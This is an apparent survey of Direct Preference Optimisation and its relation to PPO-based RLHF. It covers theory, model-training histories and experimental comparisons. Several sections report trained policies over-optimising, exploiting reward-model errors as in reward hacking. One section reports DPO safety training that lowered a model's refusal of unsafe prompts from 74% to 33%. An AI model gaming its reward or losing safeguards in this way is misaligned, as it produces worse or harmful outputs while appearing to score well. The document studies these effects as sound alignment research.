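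According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF has some protection from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The underfitted reward model keeps the final policy closer to the reference policy. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the two methods have the same mathematical optimum, but DPO may learn policies with too little regularisation.

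Azar and colleagues traced the problem to how the objective values wins. Under Bradley–Terry, maximising reward is equivalent to maximising the average log-odds of beating a response from the dataset. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, and reaching 100% counts infinitely. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the win rate itself, minus the usual KL penalty. Since a win rate cannot exceed 1, the penalty always has some influence. The loss for each pair is

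( log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap of 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. At β = 0.1 that gap is 5, which makes the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one about 148 times what they are under the reference model.

Suppose the reference policy picks two responses equally often and labellers always prefer the first. DPO's optimum always picks the first, whatever the value of β. IPO's optimum depends on β, picking the first response 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. Azar and colleagues confirmed this behaviour by training tiny policies with three possible responses, but they did not test language models.

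*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO's KL penalty can fail too, because IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. The choice of data also changes IPO's target, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes explicit. In the three-response example, C's win rate is 15 points higher than B's if the opponent is always A, but 23 points higher if the opponent is always C. The reward gap between C and B is 1 in both cases, so under Bradley–Terry the target for RLHF and DPO does not change.

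### A policy that can express the optimum

The closed form is the optimal policy if the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues state this condition in their appendix as a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. A neural network can't do this because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and changing one parameter alters the probabilities of many responses at once.

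*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what DPO does in this case. Each setting of the network's parameters implies a set of rewards, and the true rewards usually match none of these sets. DPO picks the set whose predicted choices come closest to the true choice probabilities. It measures closeness by KL divergence and weights each pair of responses by how often the pair appears in the data. Statisticians call this a projection, and call a model misspecified when it can't represent the truth. If the network can express the true rewards, DPO finds them and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the result can depend heavily on which pairs someone chose to compare.

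Their example has a policy with a single parameter, θ, and three responses, D, E and F, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives the responses probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, which is the base policy, all three are equally likely. Any change in θ that makes D more likely makes E less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between D and F. Labellers prefer D, the better of the two, so DPO raises θ until the implicit reward gap between D and F is 1. This lowers the probability of E, the best response of all. The table shows the results at β = 1, treating each dataset as if it contained only one kind of pair:

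| Policy | D (reward 1) | E (reward 2) | F (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, comparing D with F | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, comparing D with E | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

When the comparisons in the data are between D and F, DPO reverses the true preference between D and E, and the trained policy has a lower expected reward than the base policy. The calculation assumes unlimited accurate data and a perfect minimum, so neither noisy labels nor poor optimisation causes this. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't fall below the base policy's expected reward in this way. The base policy has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the RLHF objective must have at least as much expected reward.

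Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers can represent the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without restrictions, they could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to adjustments that would not change the direction of an RLHF update from the base policy.

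In the example, this means D and E must receive the same adjustment. Adding 1.5 to both leaves rewards of −0.5 for D, 0.5 for E and 0 for F, which the policy can express by lowering θ. As long as the data includes some comparisons of every pair, AuxDPO finds this solution even if most comparisons are between D and F. The policy then moves toward E, as it does under RLHF. At β = 1, the expected reward is 1.20, compared with 1.42 under RLHF, because AuxDPO matches RLHF only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point. Developers often use much smaller values, including the 0.1 and 0.5 in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, so the guarantee may not apply to many real training runs.

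Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, on a general preference dataset and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects such as law and chemistry. The base model scored 25%, DPO 27%, IPO 32% and AuxDPO 39%. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 47% and AuxDPO 52%. IPO beat DPO less consistently than AuxDPO did, and on some of the other tests it did worse than DPO.

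These gains support the repair, but they don't show how close AuxDPO comes to RLHF, which was not tested. Gopalan and colleagues also found that AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO when training could change only a small part of the network. That fits the theory, since a policy with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards. The problem might therefore be smaller in larger models, but longer responses tend to make it worse, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length and no network's parameter count can match it.

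### Data that covers the relevant responses

DPO's loss depends only on responses that appear in the dataset. Suppose labellers in the original three-response example compare A with C but never see B. Any policy that makes C about 2.96 times as likely as A then minimises the loss. The best policy does this, but so does a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. That policy has the same DPO loss as the best one, even though it scores 0.47 on the RLHF objective, below the untrained reference policy's 0.7.

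RLHF would also lack information about B, so its reward model would have to extrapolate. But RLHF samples responses from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to them, so a policy that kept producing B would incur a large penalty even though no labeller had ever seen B.

IPO is a similar example. Azar and colleagues proved that its loss has a single solution if the dataset's source can produce exactly the same set of responses as the reference policy. But no finite dataset can contain every possible response from a language model, so the probabilities of unseen responses depend on how the network generalises, which the derivation does not cover.

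DPO can fail even with wide coverage. According to Gopalan and colleagues, *The Importance of Online Data* argued that DPO needs a limit on the ratio between the probability any candidate policy gives a response and the probability the reference gives it. The example with D, E and F meets this condition, because each response starts with a probability of one third, which can at most triple. DPO still fails there if the data contains too many comparisons of one pair.

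DPO also depends on how well the reference policy covers the responses in the training data. The implicit reward divides by the reference probability, so, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, it is undefined where that probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but they may assign a tiny one to responses that another model wrote. Rafailov and colleagues faced this problem in their dialogue experiment because they did not have the model that had generated the data, so they trained Pythia to imitate the chosen responses and used the result as the reference.

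### Training to the minimum

The equivalence with RLHF holds at the minimum of DPO's loss but doesn't describe the policies that training passes through on the way. The loss depends on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Lambert shows a run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other responses, possibly including ones no labeller has seen. In the extreme case of the policy that picks B 80% of the time, C's probability fell from 0.20 to 0.15 even though labellers preferred C to A.

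Training to the minimum is often undesirable. When each pair has only one label, a flexible enough policy has no finite minimum to reach, and longer training keeps pushing the probability of rejected responses toward zero. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one defence. But the policy then depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on β, so it is no longer the closed-form policy used to justify the method.

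In PPO-based RLHF, a developer can measure the KL divergence on new samples throughout training and adjust the penalty if the policy moves too far. DPO's loss includes no such measurement. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that their dialogue model's win rate declined slightly as training continued, and asked whether this was a form of the over-optimisation that affects RLHF.

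## How DPO entered large models in late 2023 and 2024

Rafailov and colleagues released the DPO paper on 29 May 2023, with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Fourteen months later, Meta released a 405-billion-parameter model aligned with DPO. For the first few months, though, DPO had little effect on the models people used.

### The delay until autumn 2023

Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, dates the first notable DPO models to more than four months after the DPO paper. At the time, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open models described as "aligned" had only learned to imitate good responses. These groups had good reason to want a simpler method, but they first had to find data and settings that made DPO work.

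The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, seems to have been the main obstacle. Zephyr and Tülu 2, the models that changed DPO's reputation, used a peak rate of 5 × 10^−7. *RLHF progress*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives the usual default as 3 × 10^−4, 600 times higher. Lambert also suspected that a new preference dataset, UltraFeedback, had helped. In a later post, *Tülu 3*, Lambert recalls that Chris Manning, one of DPO's inventors, offered thanks for "saving DPO". Lambert worked on both models, which means much of this history comes from a participant.

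Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained it to imitate about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the top-rated response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr got 7.34, while Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, got 6.86.

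They also checked how much DPO itself contributed. The model scored 6.64 after imitation alone. Further imitation of UltraFeedback's top-rated responses lowered that to 6.19, while one pass of DPO over UltraFeedback instead raised it from 6.64 to 7.00. The improvement apparently came from contrasting good responses with worse ones, since copying the good ones did not help.

After one pass through the training data, Zephyr ranked nearly all of its training pairs correctly. Azar and colleagues' analysis predicts this kind of overfitting when each pair has a single label. The overfitting did no visible harm, and the best version of Zephyr was trained for three passes. But GPT-4 both rated the training data and judged the benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 favours models trained on its output.

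### Tülu 2 at 70 billion parameters

At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Zephyr's preference data and settings to Llama 2 models of three sizes for *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They were surprised that the settings carried over. The largest run took about seven days on a 512-core TPU system and, according to Interconnects, worked on the first attempt. The table shows scores before and after DPO. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

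| Model size | AlpacaEval win rate | TydiQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

DPO still improved chat quality at 70 billion parameters, but the drop in multilingual performance grew with model size and lowered the average. Without TydiQA, the multilingual benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter model's average would have risen by about one point. Ivison and colleagues noted that their training data was mostly English. A multilingual drop after training on such data fits the coverage problem in DPO's derivation.

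Data also made a large difference to safety. Zephyr and the smallest Tülu 2 model used the same DPO settings. On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, Zephyr produced it 64% of the time and the Tülu 2 model 0.5%. Lambert links the gap to how Zephyr's team filtered its training dialogues, removing phrases typical of a cautious assistant. The two also had different base models, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

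Ivison and colleagues chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and left a comparison with PPO at this scale to future work. In November 2023, Lambert had not yet heard of a company using DPO for a model it sold through an API, and knew of at least one that had tried DPO and moved on.

### Llama 3, Nemotron-4 and Tülu 3

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the largest documented use of DPO in this period. Meta applied the same procedure six times:

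1. Annotators compare responses from the latest models, and Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
2. The best current model writes between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best. This is rejection sampling, a use of best-of-n to produce training data.
3. A pretrained model learns to imitate these picks, along with other data.
4. DPO trains the result, mainly on the newest comparisons.

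The recipe has no online reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* notes that the reward model only filters. Still, Meta had brought back a separate reward model and fresh samples from the policy, both of which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary. The fresh samples kept the comparisons close to what the current policy would generate, which eases the coverage problem.

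Meta also changed the loss in two ways. First, it left out the special formatting tokens that mark where a message begins and ends. When the loss included them, models sometimes repeated text at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesized that this happened because these tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once.

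The other change was a likelihood term that rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability:

loss = DPO loss − 0.2 · log π(y_w|x)

According to Meta, this preserved formatting and stopped the chosen responses from losing probability, a problem called likelihood displacement that plain DPO permits. Lambert had predicted in 2023 that practitioners would add regularising terms to DPO's loss. Meta used a learning rate of 10^−5, which is 20 times Zephyr's, so not everyone needed a very low rate. The added terms may have made the higher rate safe, but Meta does not report testing this.

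Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* also lists Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, released a month before Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, among the models trained with DPO. Nvidia had also noticed that chosen responses were losing probability, and it too added a likelihood term. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reproduces a prompt that tells a language model judge to pick the better of two responses and ignore their length.

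Ai2's Tülu 3 followed in November 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024) notes that Zephyr and Tülu 2 had done well in chat but lagged on mathematics and following precise instructions. The new recipe put DPO between imitation and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards responses that pass an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Ai2 also normalised the DPO loss for length, dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, to counter the bias towards long responses in preference data. According to Lambert, DPO worked better in Ai2's experiments when some of the compared responses came from the model being trained.

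### How far the modified losses depart from the derivation

Strictly speaking, none of these modified losses is the one that Rafailov and colleagues derived. Masking is probably the mildest change. It skips only a few tokens, but they include the one that ends the response. The product of the remaining token probabilities is no longer the probability of the response, so the closed form no longer applies exactly.

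The central step of the derivation cancels the two β · log Z(x) terms, but with length normalisation they no longer fully cancel when the responses differ in length. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, dividing by length makes the chosen response's term half the size of the other, so part of the partition function stays in the comparison.

In the three-response example where labellers never see B, one of plain DPO's solutions picks B 80% of the time. With Meta's extra likelihood term and β = 1, the policy that minimises the loss gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.22, 0 and 0.78. This policy scores 0.68 on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.47 for the policy that favours B and 1.03 for the best one. The term rules out the worst outcome, but it also removes B, a decent response, because no labeller saw it. A real network would generalise, so it probably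 wouldn't push B's probability all the way to zero.

Meta's data selection also departs from the original DPO, though less obviously. Annotators marked how strongly they preferred a response, and Meta discarded the pairs where the preference was slight. Removing those pairs makes annotators' preferences look more one-sided than they were, so the implicit rewards are likely to exaggerate the gaps between responses.

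Developers had sensible reasons for each change, and the resulting models were good. The developers kept the derivation's contrast between two log-ratios but gave up the guarantee that minimising the loss yields the best policy under the RLHF objective.

### Variants that relax an assumption

Researchers were proposing new losses at the same time. By 2024, one popular training library offered seven for its DPO trainer, according to Interconnects. Some change how DPO treats preference labels. Lambert describes conservative DPO, which assumes that a fraction of the labels are wrong. If that fraction is 10%, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards predict the label with 90% confidence, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 between the two responses. Training therefore no longer pushes the gap to grow without limit. Offset DPO requires a larger gap when the labeller's preference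 is stronger.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. These labels are easier to collect from users than comparisons. The partition function does not cancel when there is only one response, so KTO compares the response's implicit reward with a baseline estimated from other examples in the batch.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO) remove the reference policy. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary imitation loss, so that one stage of training replaces two. The term compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds are π/(1 − π). SimPO's loss for each pair is

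−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a target margin. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −180, while the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100. The chosen response is far less likely in total, but its average log-probability per token is higher, at −0.9 compared with −1.0. Multiplying that difference by β = 2 gives a lead of 0.2. If γ is 0.5, the lead is smaller than the target margin, and the loss still produces a strong gradient to widen it.

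The KL penalty enters DPO through the reference policy. SimPO deletes the reference policy from the loss, which is equivalent to assuming one that assigns every response the same probability. SimPO therefore has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, and relies on a low learning rate and a short training run to do so. That may be enough in practice, but the reason can no longer be derived from the RLHF objective.

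Lambert thinks the choice of variant matters far less than the base model and the data. A later controlled comparison of 20 variants was a harder test of this claim.

### Why developers chose DPO, and what their choice shows

Memory was one reason to choose DPO over PPO. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and PPO needs more networks than DPO. DPO's reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by half. With PPO, according to Lambert, a 70-billion-parameter policy and a second model of the same size barely fitted on a 512-core TPU system. PPO also has to generate responses during training, which is slow without specialised software.

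Meta said it chose DPO for simplicity and stability. It wanted a development process that would scale, and considered reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale. For similar reasons, it chose a standard dense network over a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Ai2 was trying to beat Llama 3's results with a much smaller organisation, which Lambert says in Interconnects was a big reason for its simple three-stage recipe. DPO also made it quick to test new data, and the data often mattered more than the algorithm.

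DPO worked at 405 billion parameters. The finished Llama 3 scored 88.6 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while GPT-4o scored 85.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.0. But Llama 3's score also reflects pretraining, rejection sampling and six rounds of new data, so we can't tell from it how much DPO added or whether PPO would have added more.

Meta tried PPO but reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. This is better evidence than adoption alone, but the report gives no scores for the comparison and doesn't state the model size or how much effort went into tuning PPO. Those details matter because PPO's results depend strongly on its implementation. Interconnects reports that PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO in a test on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with the same preference data for both methods.

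## Comparisons of offline and online preference training, 2024 to 2025

In theory, DPO and PPO-based RLHF have the same best policy. During 2024, several research groups trained models both ways on the same preference data to test whether the two methods got equally close to it. Online training usually did better, though its advantage ranged from a fraction of a point on general benchmarks to the difference between working and useless code. The reason for the advantage was harder to establish, because the online methods mostly learned from the same preference labels as the offline ones.

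### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 comparisons. Both methods started from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model that had not yet gone through preference training. PPO took its prompts from the same dataset that DPO trained on, and its reward model was trained on that dataset too. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8.

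| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. The UltraFeedback row is apparently the 1.2-point result that Interconnects reported. Differences in particular skills were larger but partly cancelled out. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 points better on safety, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. PPO models were also far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of this.

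The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, and DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets in the table.

The gaps were wider in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which included harder tasks. When the team trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. They also trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Each model could write 1,000 programs per problem, check them against public tests and submit ten. The starting model solved 15.2% of the problems, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced meaningless code fragments.

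That collapse is weaker evidence about preference learning than it looks, because the two methods were trained on different information. PPO's reward came from running the model's own programs against test cases, while DPO contrasted correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset.

PPO also needed a lot of tuning. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues raised the score to 44.4% by normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. The moving reference policy departs from theory, since the objective from which DPO is derived keeps the reference policy fixed.

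### One loss, two sources of responses

PPO and DPO differ in their losses and networks as well as their data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of online sampling. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed most of these differences by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training and changing only where the responses came from.

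An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human labellers. In the offline version, a 770-million-parameter policy was trained directly on these labels. In the online version, a separate preference model of the same size was trained on the labels, then used to judge pairs of new responses from the policy. The golden model judged the final results.

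Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so tuning does not explain online training's advantage.

The comparison does have a theoretical wrinkle. Calandriello and colleagues had shown that going online changes IPO's target. Offline IPO looks for a policy that beats the responses in the dataset. Online IPO looks for one that does as well as possible against itself, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium:

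π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y beats a response from π) / β )

Some of the gap may therefore come from the new target. Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh samples, avoids this problem if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the closed-form policy is then still a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero.

Tang and colleagues next tested whether online training performs better because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair generated during an online run. An offline run that uses these pairs in their original order makes the same updates as the online run, so it produces the same policy. When they shuffled the pairs, keeping the same responses and labels, performance fell most of the way back to the ordinary offline level on every dataset except Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the pairs apparently need to come from a recent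 version of the policy, but not necessarily the current one.

Offline training also barely improved on the starting model when both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, even though that policy was very good. It worked best when at least one response came from the starting model. The model being trained seems to learn little from comparing two responses it would rarely write.

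Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed slowly, and they could not tell whether it would eventually close. They did not use state-of-the-art models, so these results are only a rough guide to how larger models behave.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO's inventors had suspected that it might over-optimise, as RLHF policies do when they exploit a reward model's mistakes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this on Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC stops widening the gap between two responses once the gap reaches a set margin.

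With all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. A formula from earlier work on reward models fitted the curve well:

quality = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b come from the data, and quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence supports the finding that quality rises and then falls as d increases more than it supports this particular formula.

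In many runs with a weak KL constraint, performance peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model over-optimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline, which supports Azar and colleagues' case for a loss with a fixed target. This is a good sign for scaling, but the evidence covers models only up to 6.9 billion parameters.

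It is difficult to know when to stop training. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which a policy ranked pairs of responses predicted its win rate. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that their offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and their online policies less than half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. A developer using DPO therefore has to sample new responses and have them judged to decide when to stop, even though the DPO loss requires neither step.

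### Likelihood displacement

Meta and Nvidia had added likelihood terms to DPO because the chosen responses were losing probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that this can happen even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless, because the probability shifted to variants such as "yes". But when they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

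The DPO loss can keep falling while both words become less likely. Suppose that the probability of "Never" in the OLMo example fell from 0.10 to 0.0001. "No" would then go from 8.5 times as likely as "Never" to 100 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss would drop from 0.69 to 0.58, even though almost 99% of the probability would be on other words.

Razin and colleagues traced the effect to how models represent words. A model stores a list of numbers for each word and scores the word by multiplying them by the corresponding numbers in its current internal state and adding up the results. Suppose each word has two numbers, one for negativity and one for mildness, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (2, −1) and "Yes" at (−2, 2). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its internal state in the direction of their difference, (0, 2), in which the negativity cancels because both words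 share it. Adding this difference to the state raises the score of "No" by 2 and lowers that of "Never" by 2, but it raises the score of "Yes" by 4.

The same thing happened in safety training meant only to teach a model to refuse unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The model's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

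A likelihood term like Meta's prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representations worked better and also raised the refusal rate. Filtering had similarly helped in Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, where removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised the share of safe responses after DPO from 71.8% to 95.8%, though it made the model less helpful.

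Displacement is sometimes desirable. If a dataset contains only mediocre responses, a good policy has to move probability away from all of them. *The Importance of Online Data* includes an example in which DPO correctly raises the probability of the best response, which is absent from the training data, while lowering the probability of both compared responses. In the 2024 experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates also rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely. Whether displacement helps depends on which responses gain probability, and DPO's loss does not control that.

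### Rival explanations for the gap

*The Importance of Online Data* attributes the gap to differences in the coverage each method needs. If a reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the best policy under the RLHF objective can't have a KL divergence from the reference policy above 2R/β, because a larger penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. RLHF therefore only needs the reference policy to cover responses that policies within this limit might produce. DPO has no such limit, so it needs the reference policy to cover everything that any candidate policy might produce.

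The paper proves that without this wider coverage, DPO can fail completely, even if its implicit rewards are nearly perfect on the reference policy's own responses. Suppose the reference policy generates responses A and B half the time each and never generates C. If slight errors in the implicit rewards lower the trained policy's total probability for A and B to 99%, the other 1% goes to C, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. The danger is smaller for real models. If C's reference probability were 10^−30 instead of zero, the 1% would add only about 0.6 nats.

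The paper's remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty measured on new samples from the policy. These samples need no labels, so HyPO does not require a reward model. On Reddit summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 nats to 49. It still scored below published PPO results, so lack of control over the KL divergence probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

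The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues is also limited evidence against the coverage explanation. It shows that a wide range of responses in the data is not enough for offline training to match online training, but it does not show that the offline policy stayed near those responses, which is the main concern in *The Importance of Online Data*.

Another explanation is that DPO's implicit reward generalises poorly to new responses. An online method can use an ordinary reward model to judge responses that no labeller has seen, while DPO relies on the policy's own probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that separate preference models judged new responses from the online run much more accurately than policies of the same size did.

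In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why online training can outperform offline training. A reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and sampling from the policy adds none. They proved that online and offline training give the same result if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. This holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover.

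They then tested the theory on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using DPO for both offline and online training. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original comparisons, and applied DPO to the best and worst. They used the same settings and number of updates as in the offline version. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, contrary to the theorem. It also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

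Several further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate. If redundant samples simply made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped.
- Online DPO still improved the offline DPO model when all the original comparisons came from a single model. The reward model's advantage therefore did not depend on having seen a wide variety of data.
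- An ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than one built from a policy's token probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The three came in the same order when used for best-of-n sampling with large n.

The last result supports the generalisation explanation but also shows it is incomplete. The implicit reward was worse even on comparisons similar to its training data, although all three reward models started from the same network and learned from the same labels.

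Swamy and colleagues propose that recognising a good response is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, you can check that a finished route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will become accurate with fewer comparisons than a policy trained on them directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

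In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of n summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A larger reward model did not noticeably help. Experiments by Ivison and colleagues suggest that this depends on the task. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised their PPO model's overall average by only 0.6 points, but it raised the score on school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, so judging mathematics apparently takes a capable model. The proposal fits the summarisation results better than its rivals do, but Pythia models and short summaries are a narrow basis for a general explanation.

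### How far fresh pairs close the gap

Defenders of DPO can reply that these experiments show a problem with fixed datasets rather than with the DPO loss, because the online version in Swamy and colleagues' experiments also used DPO. Tang and colleagues likewise point out that an offline algorithm with regularly updated data is effectively an online one.

Xu and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO. The current model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, DPO trains on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats. In the table, each method starts from a Llama 2 7B model already trained to imitate safe responses. Helpfulness is scored relative to a public model trained on the same dataset.

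| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Training DPO iteratively on fresh preference pairs closed the whole safety gap between DPO and PPO but none of the helpfulness gap. On Anthropic's dialogues, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 under an outside reward model, so iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap.

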